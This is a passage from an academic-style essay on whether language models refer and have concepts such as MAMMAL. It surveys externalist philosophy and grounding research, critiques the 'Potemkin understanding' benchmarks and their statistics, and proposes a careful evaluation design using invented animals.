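Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They describe a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his only information about Peano fits Gödel. His sentence is about Peano because he got the name from people who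 got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace the same sentence, it would not be about anyone, because no such chain would connect their tracks to Peano.

Putnam extended the point to general terms. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, which he called XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the two populations believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people there had been talking about. Putnam also said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, partly because he deferred to people who could. The same may hold for thoughts, since Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis even though he wrongly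 believes he has it in his thigh.

If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, a language model's lack of experience with Peano doesn't by itself prevent it from referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that models have only the forms of words to work with. The histories of the words in the training text link them to things, whether or not the model can detect the links. The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses those words. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model seems more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have proved it.

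They end with an imagined man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy can refer to Peano, which is hard to explain if reference requires contact through the senses. But Izzy is also a human who wants to get out, and readers may credit him with reference because they assume he has thoughts and wishes. Whether a model has those is disputed.

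*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that inheritance explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but that this account is incomplete. The word "mammal" in a printed zoology textbook, for example, refers to mammals, even though the textbook has no concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers. Inheritance could make a model's state a concept of mammals only if that state were already suitable for being a concept.

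Butlin makes limited use of externalism, arguing that once a chatbot has representations it can recombine, language can settle which things they are about. The chatbot may defer to users, for instance by no longer calling a pen mark on the skin a "tattoo" when someone corrects it. It may also rely on people as instruments. If it activates a certain state whenever users say they have a headache, that state will correlate fairly reliably with headaches, though the chatbot has never had one. A birdwatcher with poor hearing can keep track of curlews in the same way, through a friend who mentions them.

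### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke added that someone who hears a name borrows its reference only if he intends to use it for the same person as the speaker did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. A language model may not meet it either, because it may have no intentions of this kind.

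Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if speakers need an intention, it must be a very undemanding one. It can't be an intention to speak of whoever fits Luke's beliefs, because that would be Gödel. It also can't require thinking about speech communities, because small children refer to things without having the concept of one. At most, Luke must be implicitly set to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can be set in that way.

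Millière and Buckner survey other philosophers' attempts to explain reference without this intention. Koch argues that a model's design can take its place. Developers build the model to reproduce the patterns of its training text, so its use of "Napoleon" continues earlier use even if the model has no intention to do so. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass reference on, as it seems to when people use a name involuntarily. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to libraries and printing presses. They hold that a model's sentences have meaning because they derive from sentences that people wrote, a view they call bibliotechnism.

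These proposals work best when a model repeats an established word. But models also seem to introduce names. A model asked to draw a whale with keyboard characters and label the parts may call a curl of brackets above the head "the Plume" and go on to discuss it. Nobody had used that name for that curl before, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They answer that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name something, if the best explanation of its behaviour credits it with them. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which a model might get from processing its input and its own earlier output.

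Kripke's aardvark creates a similar difficulty for Koch. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon, a competent chatbot will use the name for the aardvark and can still answer a question about Waterloo in the next sentence. Reproducing old patterns of use isn't enough to explain this, because something in the model has to distinguish the two uses. Whatever does this might be all the intention that borrowing a name requires. The problem of new names doesn't directly affect "mammal", which is an old word, but it does affect any test in which a model must name and discuss a newly invented kind of animal.

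### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism but conclude that a model's outputs mean nothing. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she is talking about that kind of bat. Yet what she said seems false. If it is, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

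Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word. The marks that spell "mammal" could mean anything in some possible language, and a speaker's beliefs and intentions tie them to English. The intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention is a matter of which concept leads her to say "bat". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a language model could do this. The program that splits text into tokens assigns "bat" the same number whatever it means. The model is trained only to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about how tokens go together. When a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal and can fly, readers give the sentence an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it.

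The point about tokens applies only to the first step of the computation, before attention has brought in the surrounding words. If a user has just asked which mammals can fly, the numbers for "bat" in the later layers will differ from those in a conversation about cricket, and the difference can affect whether the model writes about the animal or the cricket bat. This is close to having two states for one word, one of which leads the model to produce its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the states track the words that appear around "bat" and not bats themselves. That is a substantial reply, but it is Butlin's point about function, and the example of Sita doesn't help establish it.

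Lederman and Mahowald claim that a model's outputs depend causally on whether its training text is intelligible. One objection imagines a community that produced the same texts as English speakers but meant something very different by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, so it apparently responds to the statistics of the text and not to its meaning. But this doesn't prove that the model's words fail to refer. According to externalists, people on Earth and Twin Earth can also be alike on the inside while their words refer to different liquids.

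### Living on other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them. Alternatively, she types a prompt, a trained model produces an output, and she interprets that. They count an output as sound when it meets this condition:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

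Here *h* is the asker's situation, including her question and what she already knows. P_human(h) is the set of claims that a suitably informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. Every claim in P_AI(h) must also be in P_human(h). Suppose someone asks about whales, and reliable texts support "whales are mammals" and "whales breathe air". A model that writes only the first claim passes, but one that writes both and adds "whales lay eggs" fails. Floridi and colleagues call any such failure a hallucination.

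In the diagram by Floridi and colleagues, people also have an arrow for experience that leads directly to the world, and the model has none. Human writers connected the word "snow" to snow by seeing and touching it and by answering to one another for what they said, and models exploit the results. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, which they call "epistemic parasitism".

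The word "circumvent" may correctly describe where a text-only model gets its connection to whales. But people also borrow connections that others made. Luke never met Peano, and few readers have seen a pangolin. Floridi and colleagues would say that a person who borrows has at least grounded other words for herself, which is Harnad's point about needing a starting set of grounded words. Their stronger claim, that hallucinations result from the lack of grounding, isn't well supported. Ishmael had spent months among whales and still called them fish, so contact with a thing doesn't prevent errors about it. Floridi and colleagues' condition for hallucination also compares the model's output with human texts rather than with the world, so it would count a true discovery that no text supports as a hallucination.

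### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

If sensory experience contributes something that text can't supply, its absence should be measurable. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can find no difference between the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those representations. Any difference should be largest for words closely tied to the senses.

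Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such a difference with about 4,442 words. They took human ratings from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, concrete and familiar they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each sense and through actions with body parts such as the hand or mouth. To get comparable data from a model, researchers usually adapt the instructions given to people and ask the model for a number on the same scale, as *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes.

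The models' ratings resembled people's most closely on dimensions unrelated to sensing or movement, less closely on sensory dimensions, and only minimally on movement dimensions. Models also trained on images came closer to people on dimensions related to vision. This is what we would expect if images supplied what text lacked, though models with and without image training may differ in other ways. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) had already reported that learning from language alone gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge", but suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the comparison as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through particular senses.

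These ratings are evidence about conceptions more than about concepts. Someone who rates how much she experiences whales by touch is reporting on human life, and a model has to predict her rating. It could predict such ratings badly and still treat whales, bats and pangolins as the same kind of animal. Some of the gap may also have causes other than missing senses. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues found that further training on some of the human ratings, with no sensory input added, substantially improved models' ratings of other words.

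The way researchers ask may also affect the result. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for abstract concepts. It tested 21 models and compared how much the properties drew on the senses, emotion, social life and so on. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people, so the gap isn't confined to things one can see or touch. But the paper cites a 2024 study by Trott in which models approximated the ratings that people give words for emotion and for the senses. So a model may be able to predict roughly how people would rate JUSTICE for emotion, yet not mention emotion when it describes justice.

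### What people born blind know about colour

Locke wrote of a blind man who had studied hard to understand colours and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that words can't give anyone a simple idea, such as the idea of a colour. Research with people blind from birth suggests that words can convey more than he thought.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. This was surprising because sighted people find an animal's colour easier to put into words than its shape or texture. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Their mistakes suggested that they inferred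 an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they tended to judge that bats had the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups made similar judgements about why things have the colours they do. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, but not two cars. They also reasoned in the same way about objects the researchers had invented.

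Even a text-only language model will say that bananas are yellow, because the sentence is common. *The Grounding Gap* also cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which models recovered aspects of how colours resemble one another from text alone. Blind people can understand colour without knowing what colour particular things are, so a list of correct colours is poor evidence that a model understands colour. A model would give better evidence by working out what colours to expect of things that no text describes.

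Some philosophers think that a full concept of red or of pain requires having experienced it. They call these phenomenal concepts, and a system without conscious experience would lack them. Butlin doubts that phenomenal concepts exist. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns all about colour from books while living in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argued that if Mary can borrow the public concept RED from other speakers, as people borrow ELM, she has it before she leaves the room. Even if Ball is wrong, MAMMAL is unlikely to be a phenomenal concept, because no sensation is distinctive of mammals.

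The comparison with blind people is limited because they lack only one sense. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language through touch and went on to write books. Izzy exists only in a thought experiment, and no real person is known to have acquired concepts without any senses, so there is no human case to show whether text alone could be enough.

### Models that take images and use tools

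Many deployed models now accept images, and many can search the web, run programs or operate other software. Arguments that assume a model has only text no longer apply to them. Unlike the octopus in the thought experiment, which could not pick out a coconut, a model trained on images can often pick out a whale. *Language writ large* treats models as completely lacking sensorimotor grounding, which describes a text-only model better than one that has learned from photographs. Butlin's claim that language models have purely linguistic functions also fails for any model trained to complete tasks outside the text.

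Training a model on images may not give it concepts of the things pictured, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that such training is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One common method trains a model to match pictures with captions. The model can do well by associating "whale" with a dark shape in blue water, which connects captions to pictures, both made by people, but doesn't necessarily track whales. On Mollo and Millière's account, reference depends on whether training favoured a model's internal states because they were right about the world, which could be true of a text-only model and false of one trained on images.

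Some evidence also suggests that taking images as input doesn't make models use language as people do. When people understand a sentence, they seem to activate traces of seeing and acting. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* adapted experiments on this effect to test models that take images, in four preregistered studies. According to Floridi and colleagues' summary, the models responded to some visual features but differed from people in their responses to what objects can be used for and how objects are oriented.

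Floridi and colleagues don't think cameras or tools change their conclusion. They classify photographs, sensor readings and search results as more content, which the model processes without any experience of the world. This makes sense for a caption or a web page, which somebody wrote, but it is much less convincing for a signal from an underwater microphone that picks up a passing whale. The whale causes that signal, and no person has to interpret it first. A marine biologist who listens through the same microphone also hears a processed signal, and nobody denies that she is in touch with the whale. To distinguish her from the model, Floridi and colleagues have to rely on her conscious experience, which none of the usual standards for having a concept requires.

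Several other objections do not depend on what equipment a model has. Searle imagined a robot with a camera and still denied that it understood anything. Training on more than text would remove one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions, but it would not affect their argument that words need intentions. A follower of Brandom will still ask who is responsible for the claim that the animal on the beach is a whale.

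In Butlin's argument, it matters whether a model is trained with new equipment or only connected to it afterwards. If a company connects a finished text model to a microphone, identifying whales is an expedient function, as opening paint tins is for a screwdriver. If the company trains the model on recordings and corrects it whenever it mistakes a ship's engine for a whale, the states that training favours have a function that concerns whales. An evaluator has to find out how the developers trained a product, because the list of inputs it accepts doesn't show which of these happened.

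## Testing whether a model can use the concepts it defines

An evaluator who knows nothing about a model's training can still check whether it uses a concept the way it defines it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) did this for seven models and 32 concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their opening example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, explained the scheme correctly. It then wrote words that didn't rhyme where the scheme needed a rhyme and, when asked, recognised that they didn't. The researchers use the term "potemkin" for a model's misuse of a concept after it has passed the questions that would show understanding in a person. The term refers to the sham villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up to impress Catherine the Great.

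### Why an exam works for people

A biology exam contains only a few of the possible questions about mammals, yet teachers take a good mark as evidence that a student could answer the rest. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

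To make this exact, they take the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function:

f : X → {0, 1}

An interpretation of a concept is a function that gives a string 1 if the string is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation, and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is f\*.

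Suppose people misunderstood MAMMAL in only two ways, by taking mammals to be exactly the animals with fur or exactly the animals that bear live young.

| Interpretation | Whale | Platypus | Pangolin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Has fur" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Bears live young" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A possible model | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A person who identifies mammals by fur will misclassify the whale, and one who identifies them by live birth will misclassify the platypus. Together the two animals make a keystone set, because a person who classifies both correctly has no misunderstanding of the concept. A model may have learned both answers from quizzes and still classify the pangolin as a reptile. It would then have what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, since its interpretation agrees with the correct one, f\*, on the whole keystone set but not everywhere, and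 the pangolin would be a potemkin.

So a human exam is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, or even if every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can have too. Nobody has shown that either condition holds, and there is little reason to expect it of systems that learn so differently from people. This part of the argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on the results of the experiments.

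The definition of understanding is too strict, though, because it requires agreement with f\* on every string. An adult who defines "mammal" perfectly but thinks the dugong is a fish would count as misunderstanding the concept, when it is more natural to say that she has the concept but has a gap in her conception of it. The framework also assigns each model a single fixed interpretation, but a model may judge the same example differently when someone rephrases or repeats the question.

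### Define, classify, generate, edit

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their first test of understanding, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what a haiku is. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, such as slant rhyme and paradox; nine concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, where no player can do better without another doing worse; and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. By the researchers' own grading, the models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent).

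When a model had defined a concept correctly, they looked at how it did on three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** The model says whether something is a true instance of the concept. Each literary and game-theory concept had five true and five false instances. For the biases, the model read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and said whether the writer showed a given bias.
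- **Generation:** The model produces an instance that meets extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity", or construct a game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes.
- **Editing:** The model changes something so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. For a Reddit post, it supplies one line that would introduce a bias or remove it.

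The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A guesser would get half the classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that a rate of 1 would match guessing. The models therefore got 27.5 per cent of the classifications wrong.

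They didn't double the generation and editing rates, so the models did fail 40 per cent of those tasks. At least one critic has halved all three rates, which makes failures at generation and editing look half as common as they were. The detailed results show that this is a mistake. Each model gave one reply for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate for generation there was 0.78, or seven out of nine. Halving that rate would mean that three and a half replies failed, which is impossible.

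The results look quite different when separated by domain. This table shows the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, with the classification rates halved to undo their earlier doubling.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising instances but bad at constructing them. Google's Gemini 2.0 got about 18 per cent of the classifications wrong and failed every generation task. With biases, the models were better at producing examples than at recognising them. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in writing or editing examples of biases but got 31 per cent of the Reddit classifications wrong. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects how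 the models did in that area.

Even after defining a concept correctly, these models thus had roughly a one-in-four chance of misclassifying the next example. This is a serious problem for treating a good definition of "mammal" as proof that a model has the concept MAMMAL. It doesn't show that the definitions were worthless as evidence, because the models gave only 13 wrong ones, too few to tell whether a model that defines a concept well also uses it better than a model that defines it badly.

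### Ten right answers in a row

One definition may be too small a keystone. A teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times, as well as state it. Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass the keystone. They counted the model as understanding the concept only if it then got ten more classification questions right. Adding more examples to the keystone brought only modest gains.

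The standard of ten further right answers is severe. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.725, and the questions are independent, the probability of ten in a row is:

0.725¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

It would pass about 4 per cent of the time. Even someone who was right 95 per cent of the time would pass only about 60 per cent of the time. A low pass rate on this standard mostly reflects the fact that the models get about a quarter of the questions wrong, though it sounds more alarming.

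The average can also hide differences between concepts. If a model gets everything right for half its concepts and 45 per cent right for the others, its average is again 72.5 per cent, but it would pass the ten-question test for the first half and almost never for the rest. An evaluator who cares about MAMMAL needs many results for that concept alone, because with ten examples and an accuracy around 72.5 per cent, the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

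### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that misclassifies examples might have a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues tested the original seven models plus o1-mini and o3-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. They asked each model to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether that text was an instance of the concept.

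The score is again twice the mismatch rate, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance. The overall incoherence score was 0.22, a mismatch in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, so each rejected about three in ten of its own classifications, while o3-mini scored 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of concepts is incoherent as well as mistaken. That seems right for Claude 3.5, which did slightly worse than chance on game theory, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. R1's judgments about the biases were consistent in all 110 cases, but about 41 per cent of its Reddit classifications differed from the psychologists' labels. Either R1 had a stable idea of the biases that differed from the psychologists', or real posts are much harder to judge than examples written on request.

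*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of consistency exactly. Suppose a model is asked to name a noble gas, and let **v** record which responses it believes are valid. The model is consistent if it accepts exactly the responses marked valid in **v** when judging, and gives a probability above zero to exactly those responses when generating. A real model can hardly meet this definition exactly, because it normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, but a test can check how close it comes.

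By this definition, a model is consistent if its answers agree with its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. For example, a model could name the whale as an animal that isn't a mammal, later answer that a whale isn't a mammal, and still be consistent.

### The automated lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test in which the model writes, answers and grades its own questions. They first gave each model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model got one right, they had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. They also had it alter its answers to introduce a subtle error. The same model then graded both versions, and should have accepted the originals and rejected the altered ones. The models' grades differed from the expected ones in 31 per cent of cases, and the researchers doubled this figure to get the reported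 potemkin rate of 0.62.

They call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, then either the answer or the grade was wrong, and they argue that either error shows misunderstanding. If the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, the test misses the failure, so the true rate could only be higher. In their example, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. A Claude model answers that the two people are third cousins, which is correct because they share great-great-grandparents, but it then does not agree with its own answer.

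The argument works only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. That is doubtful because the grading prompt tells the model to mark an answer correct only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is correct. A model following this instruction could understand the concept and still reject a right answer because of one imprecise phrase.

Newer models do grade this strictly. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or swapping key words. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, caught 96 per cent of the false definitions but also rejected 84 per cent of the genuine ones. With reasoning on, it still rejected 67 per cent of the genuine ones. When the researchers read 50 of those rejections,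 they found the criticism coherent and accurate in 62 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 had simply demanded more of a definition than the standard did. (The prompt they print has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models had to guess the term, some of the rejections were reasonable.)

The altered answers can produce false potemkins. If the model's "subtle error" is harmless, the answer is still right and a grader correctly accepts it, but the test counts a potemkin. If the original answer was wrong, the change might even correct it. Failing to write a convincing wrong answer on request is also weak evidence of a missing concept, since developers work hard to train models not to give wrong answers.

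The 0.62 figure also doesn't set a minimum for how many answers were wrong. A model could answer every question correctly and catch every altered answer, but reject six in ten of its own correct answers. Its mismatch rate would then be 30 per cent and its reported score 0.60. The 0.62 is better read as a 31 per cent rate of disagreement between a model's answers and its grades, though many of those disagreements may be real potemkins.

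### People, labels and slips

By definition, a person who passes a keystone makes no mistakes with the concept, so the study's conclusion depends on how people would have done on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people. They show selected mistakes that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They are probably right about some of these, but an error rate of 27.5 per cent means little without a human rate to compare it with.

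People also recite definitions they can't apply. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that academic exams don't always reflect students' abilities, and most teachers have met students who can state a theorem perfectly but can't use it. If people who define Pareto optimality correctly also misjudge one game in five, then a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. The study would still have measured a gap between defining a concept and using it, but that gap wouldn't distinguish models from people.

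Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one Reddit post, a nineteen-year-old worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and never talks about herself. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree, and the answer may depend on facts that only the girlfriend knows. Three psychologists voted on each such question, and when they split two to one, the study would have marked the outvoted psychologist wrong too. Six of the seven models made their highest share of classification errors on the biases. We would expect this if many labels were doubtful, but it could also mean that the posts were hard.

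The generation tasks test more than the concept. To write a rhyme, a model has to know how words sound, but its tokens represent written text. When GPT-4o produced the bad rhyme, it also recognised that the words didn't rhyme, and noticing one's own errors is some evidence of having a concept. Many people have done something similar when trying to write a sonnet, contrary to Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that no human would give this combination of answers. A model might likewise know exactly what Pareto optimality is but lose track of the numbers while building a game in which no payoff appears twice.

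Neither complaint applies strongly to the game-theory classifications. One can calculate whether a game is zero-sum, and the model only has to answer yes or no. The seven models still got about 21 per cent wrong, which is the study's strongest evidence that they couldn't reliably use the concepts they had defined. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven that reasons at length before answering, got 9 per cent wrong, so some of the other models' errors may have come from answering too quickly rather than from lacking the concept.

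### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no published rerun of the define-and-use benchmark on 2026 models. The closest successor comes from Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts that the models themselves had identified in benchmark questions. In most of their twelve tests, a model writes something with a certain property and then says whether its own text has that property. They correct for chance as follows:

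corrected agreement = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the observed agreement and p₀ is the agreement expected from guessing. For a yes-or-no question, p₀ is ½, so the result equals 1 minus the 2025 study's doubled mismatch rate.

Corrected agreement across the ten models was 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, equivalent to raw agreement of about 94 and 84 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. When the models had to list several examples and then confirm that all of them were valid, agreement fell to 0.60.

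GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in the earlier study, yet Mancoridis and Hitzig found near-perfect agreement for it on several of their tests with examples and attributes. The same model can evidently look incoherent with one set of concepts and prompts and coherent with another, so these scores don't show progress since 2025.

The newer design also has a weakness that the 2025 incoherence test avoided. In all ten tests about reasoning, examples and attributes, the consistent answer is "yes". Even after requesting an invalid example, the researchers ask whether the text is an invalid example. A program that always said yes would get a perfect score on all ten. It would have scored no better than chance on the 2025 test, because the same question followed both examples and non-examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

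In one of their tests, the models had to answer a question correctly with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They did no better than guessing, with a corrected agreement of −0.08. A result from Ejaz and colleagues suggests one way this can happen. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the researchers deleted those last four words. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition but described a failure of the primary element in its explanation, so it had filled the gap from its own knowledge. A human expert could easily do the same, so missing an omission can be a sign that a reader knows the concept well.

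Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared consistency with a set of mistakes that physicians had confirmed in models' medical answers. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. But within a single model, consistency about a concept didn't predict more or fewer mistakes. The comparison covered so few models that the result may not hold up, but it doesn't support the idea that a self-consistent model is more likely to be right.

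### Repeating the test

An evaluator who wanted to repeat the test for MAMMAL could avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Choose the animals and settle the labels before running anything. A hundred animals, half of them mammals, would bring the standard error down to about 4.5 points at 72.5 per cent accuracy. Include some whose looks mislead, have several zoologists label them independently, and drop any on which they disagree. (Invented animals need a test of their own.)
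2. Ask for a definition in a separate conversation, and have someone outside the project grade it. Continue even if the definition is wrong. With enough models and concepts, this shows whether good definitions predict good use.
3. Ask about each animal in a new conversation. Ask half the time whether it is a mammal and half the time whether it is not, so that a habit of saying yes can't pass for knowledge. Repeat each question several times.
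4. Ask the model for examples of mammals, at first with no other conditions. Then add conditions, such as a required word or theme, and grade those separately from whether the animal is a mammal.
5. Give the model descriptions of animals and ask for a change that would make a mammal into a non-mammal, or the reverse.
6. Show the model its own examples and non-examples in new conversations, and ask whether each is a mammal. Have a zoologist check them too, because otherwise a mismatch doesn't reveal whether the example or the judgement was wrong.
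7. Give the same tasks to people who have defined "mammal" correctly.
8. Report the plain percentage of wrong answers for each task beside the human figure, without doubling. For classification, report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, since GPT-5.2's 96 per cent success with false definitions looked excellent until Ejaz and colleagues counted the genuine ones it had rejected.
9. Where the model does worse than people, remove whatever the task demanded besides the concept and run it again. Errors that disappear were probably slips, and errors that remain are evidence against the concept.

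## Testing inference, new categories and new combinations

However carefully a test on real animals is marked, the answers may appear in the model's training text. To avoid this problem, a tester can invent an animal, tell the model that "daxes" are mammals, and ask whether daxes feed their young milk. The training text can't have contained the answer, so the model has to infer it from what it has learned about mammals.

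### A test with an invented animal

The plain question is still too easy. "Mammal" and "milk" turn up together so often that a model could say yes because the prompt contains one and the question contains the other, whatever the prompt says about daxes. A better test adds versions in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| Version | The prompt says | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
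| Plain | Daxes are mammals. | Do daxes feed their young milk? | Yes |
| Distractor | Daxes are mammals. Feps are fish. | Do feps feed their young milk? | No |
| Exception | Daxes are mammals but, unlike most mammals, they lay eggs. | Do daxes feed their young milk? | Yes |
| Reversed premise | Daxes breathe air. | Are daxes mammals? | Can't tell |
| Whole kind | Mammals are widespread. Daxes are mammals. | Are daxes widespread? | Can't tell |

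In the distractor version, "mammals" and "milk" both appear, but the question is about the other animal. The exception should block only the inference that daxes bear live young. The other inferences about mammals should still hold, as they do for the platypus. A model fails if it drops all its usual inferences about mammals because of the exception, or if it ignores the exception and writes that daxes bear live young.

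The reversed premise checks the direction of the inference. All mammals breathe air, but so do birds and lizards, so breathing air doesn't show that an animal is a mammal. An evaluator should pair this item with "Daxes feed their young milk", which makes it reasonable to conclude that daxes are mammals. Otherwise a model could pass by rejecting every backwards inference. The last row uses a distinction, explained in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), between generic sentences about a kind as a whole and those about its members. Mammals are widespread as a group, yet a species of mammal may live on one small island.

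The invented words also need to be chosen carefully, because some already have associations. Psychologists have used "dax" for decades, so it appears in many research papers. It is also the name of the German stock index and sounds exactly like "Dachs", the German word for badger, a mammal. Programs can generate pronounceable non-words with no such history, and an evaluator should use several so that no result depends on one.

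### Invented words in 2022

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) is a large early test of this kind. It is built from 3,645 properties of 521 everyday things, mostly collected by asking people what the things are like. Each item is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one respect. For example, the test compares the probability a model gives to "can fly" after "A robin" with its probability after "A penguin". Guessing would score 50 per cent.

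With real words, the 22 models were good at picking which of two things has a property when the two were very different, such as a lion and tea for "is a mammal". They did much worse when the two were similar, such as a walrus and a shark. GPT-J, the strongest model, scored at most 76 per cent on pairs chosen for their similarity.

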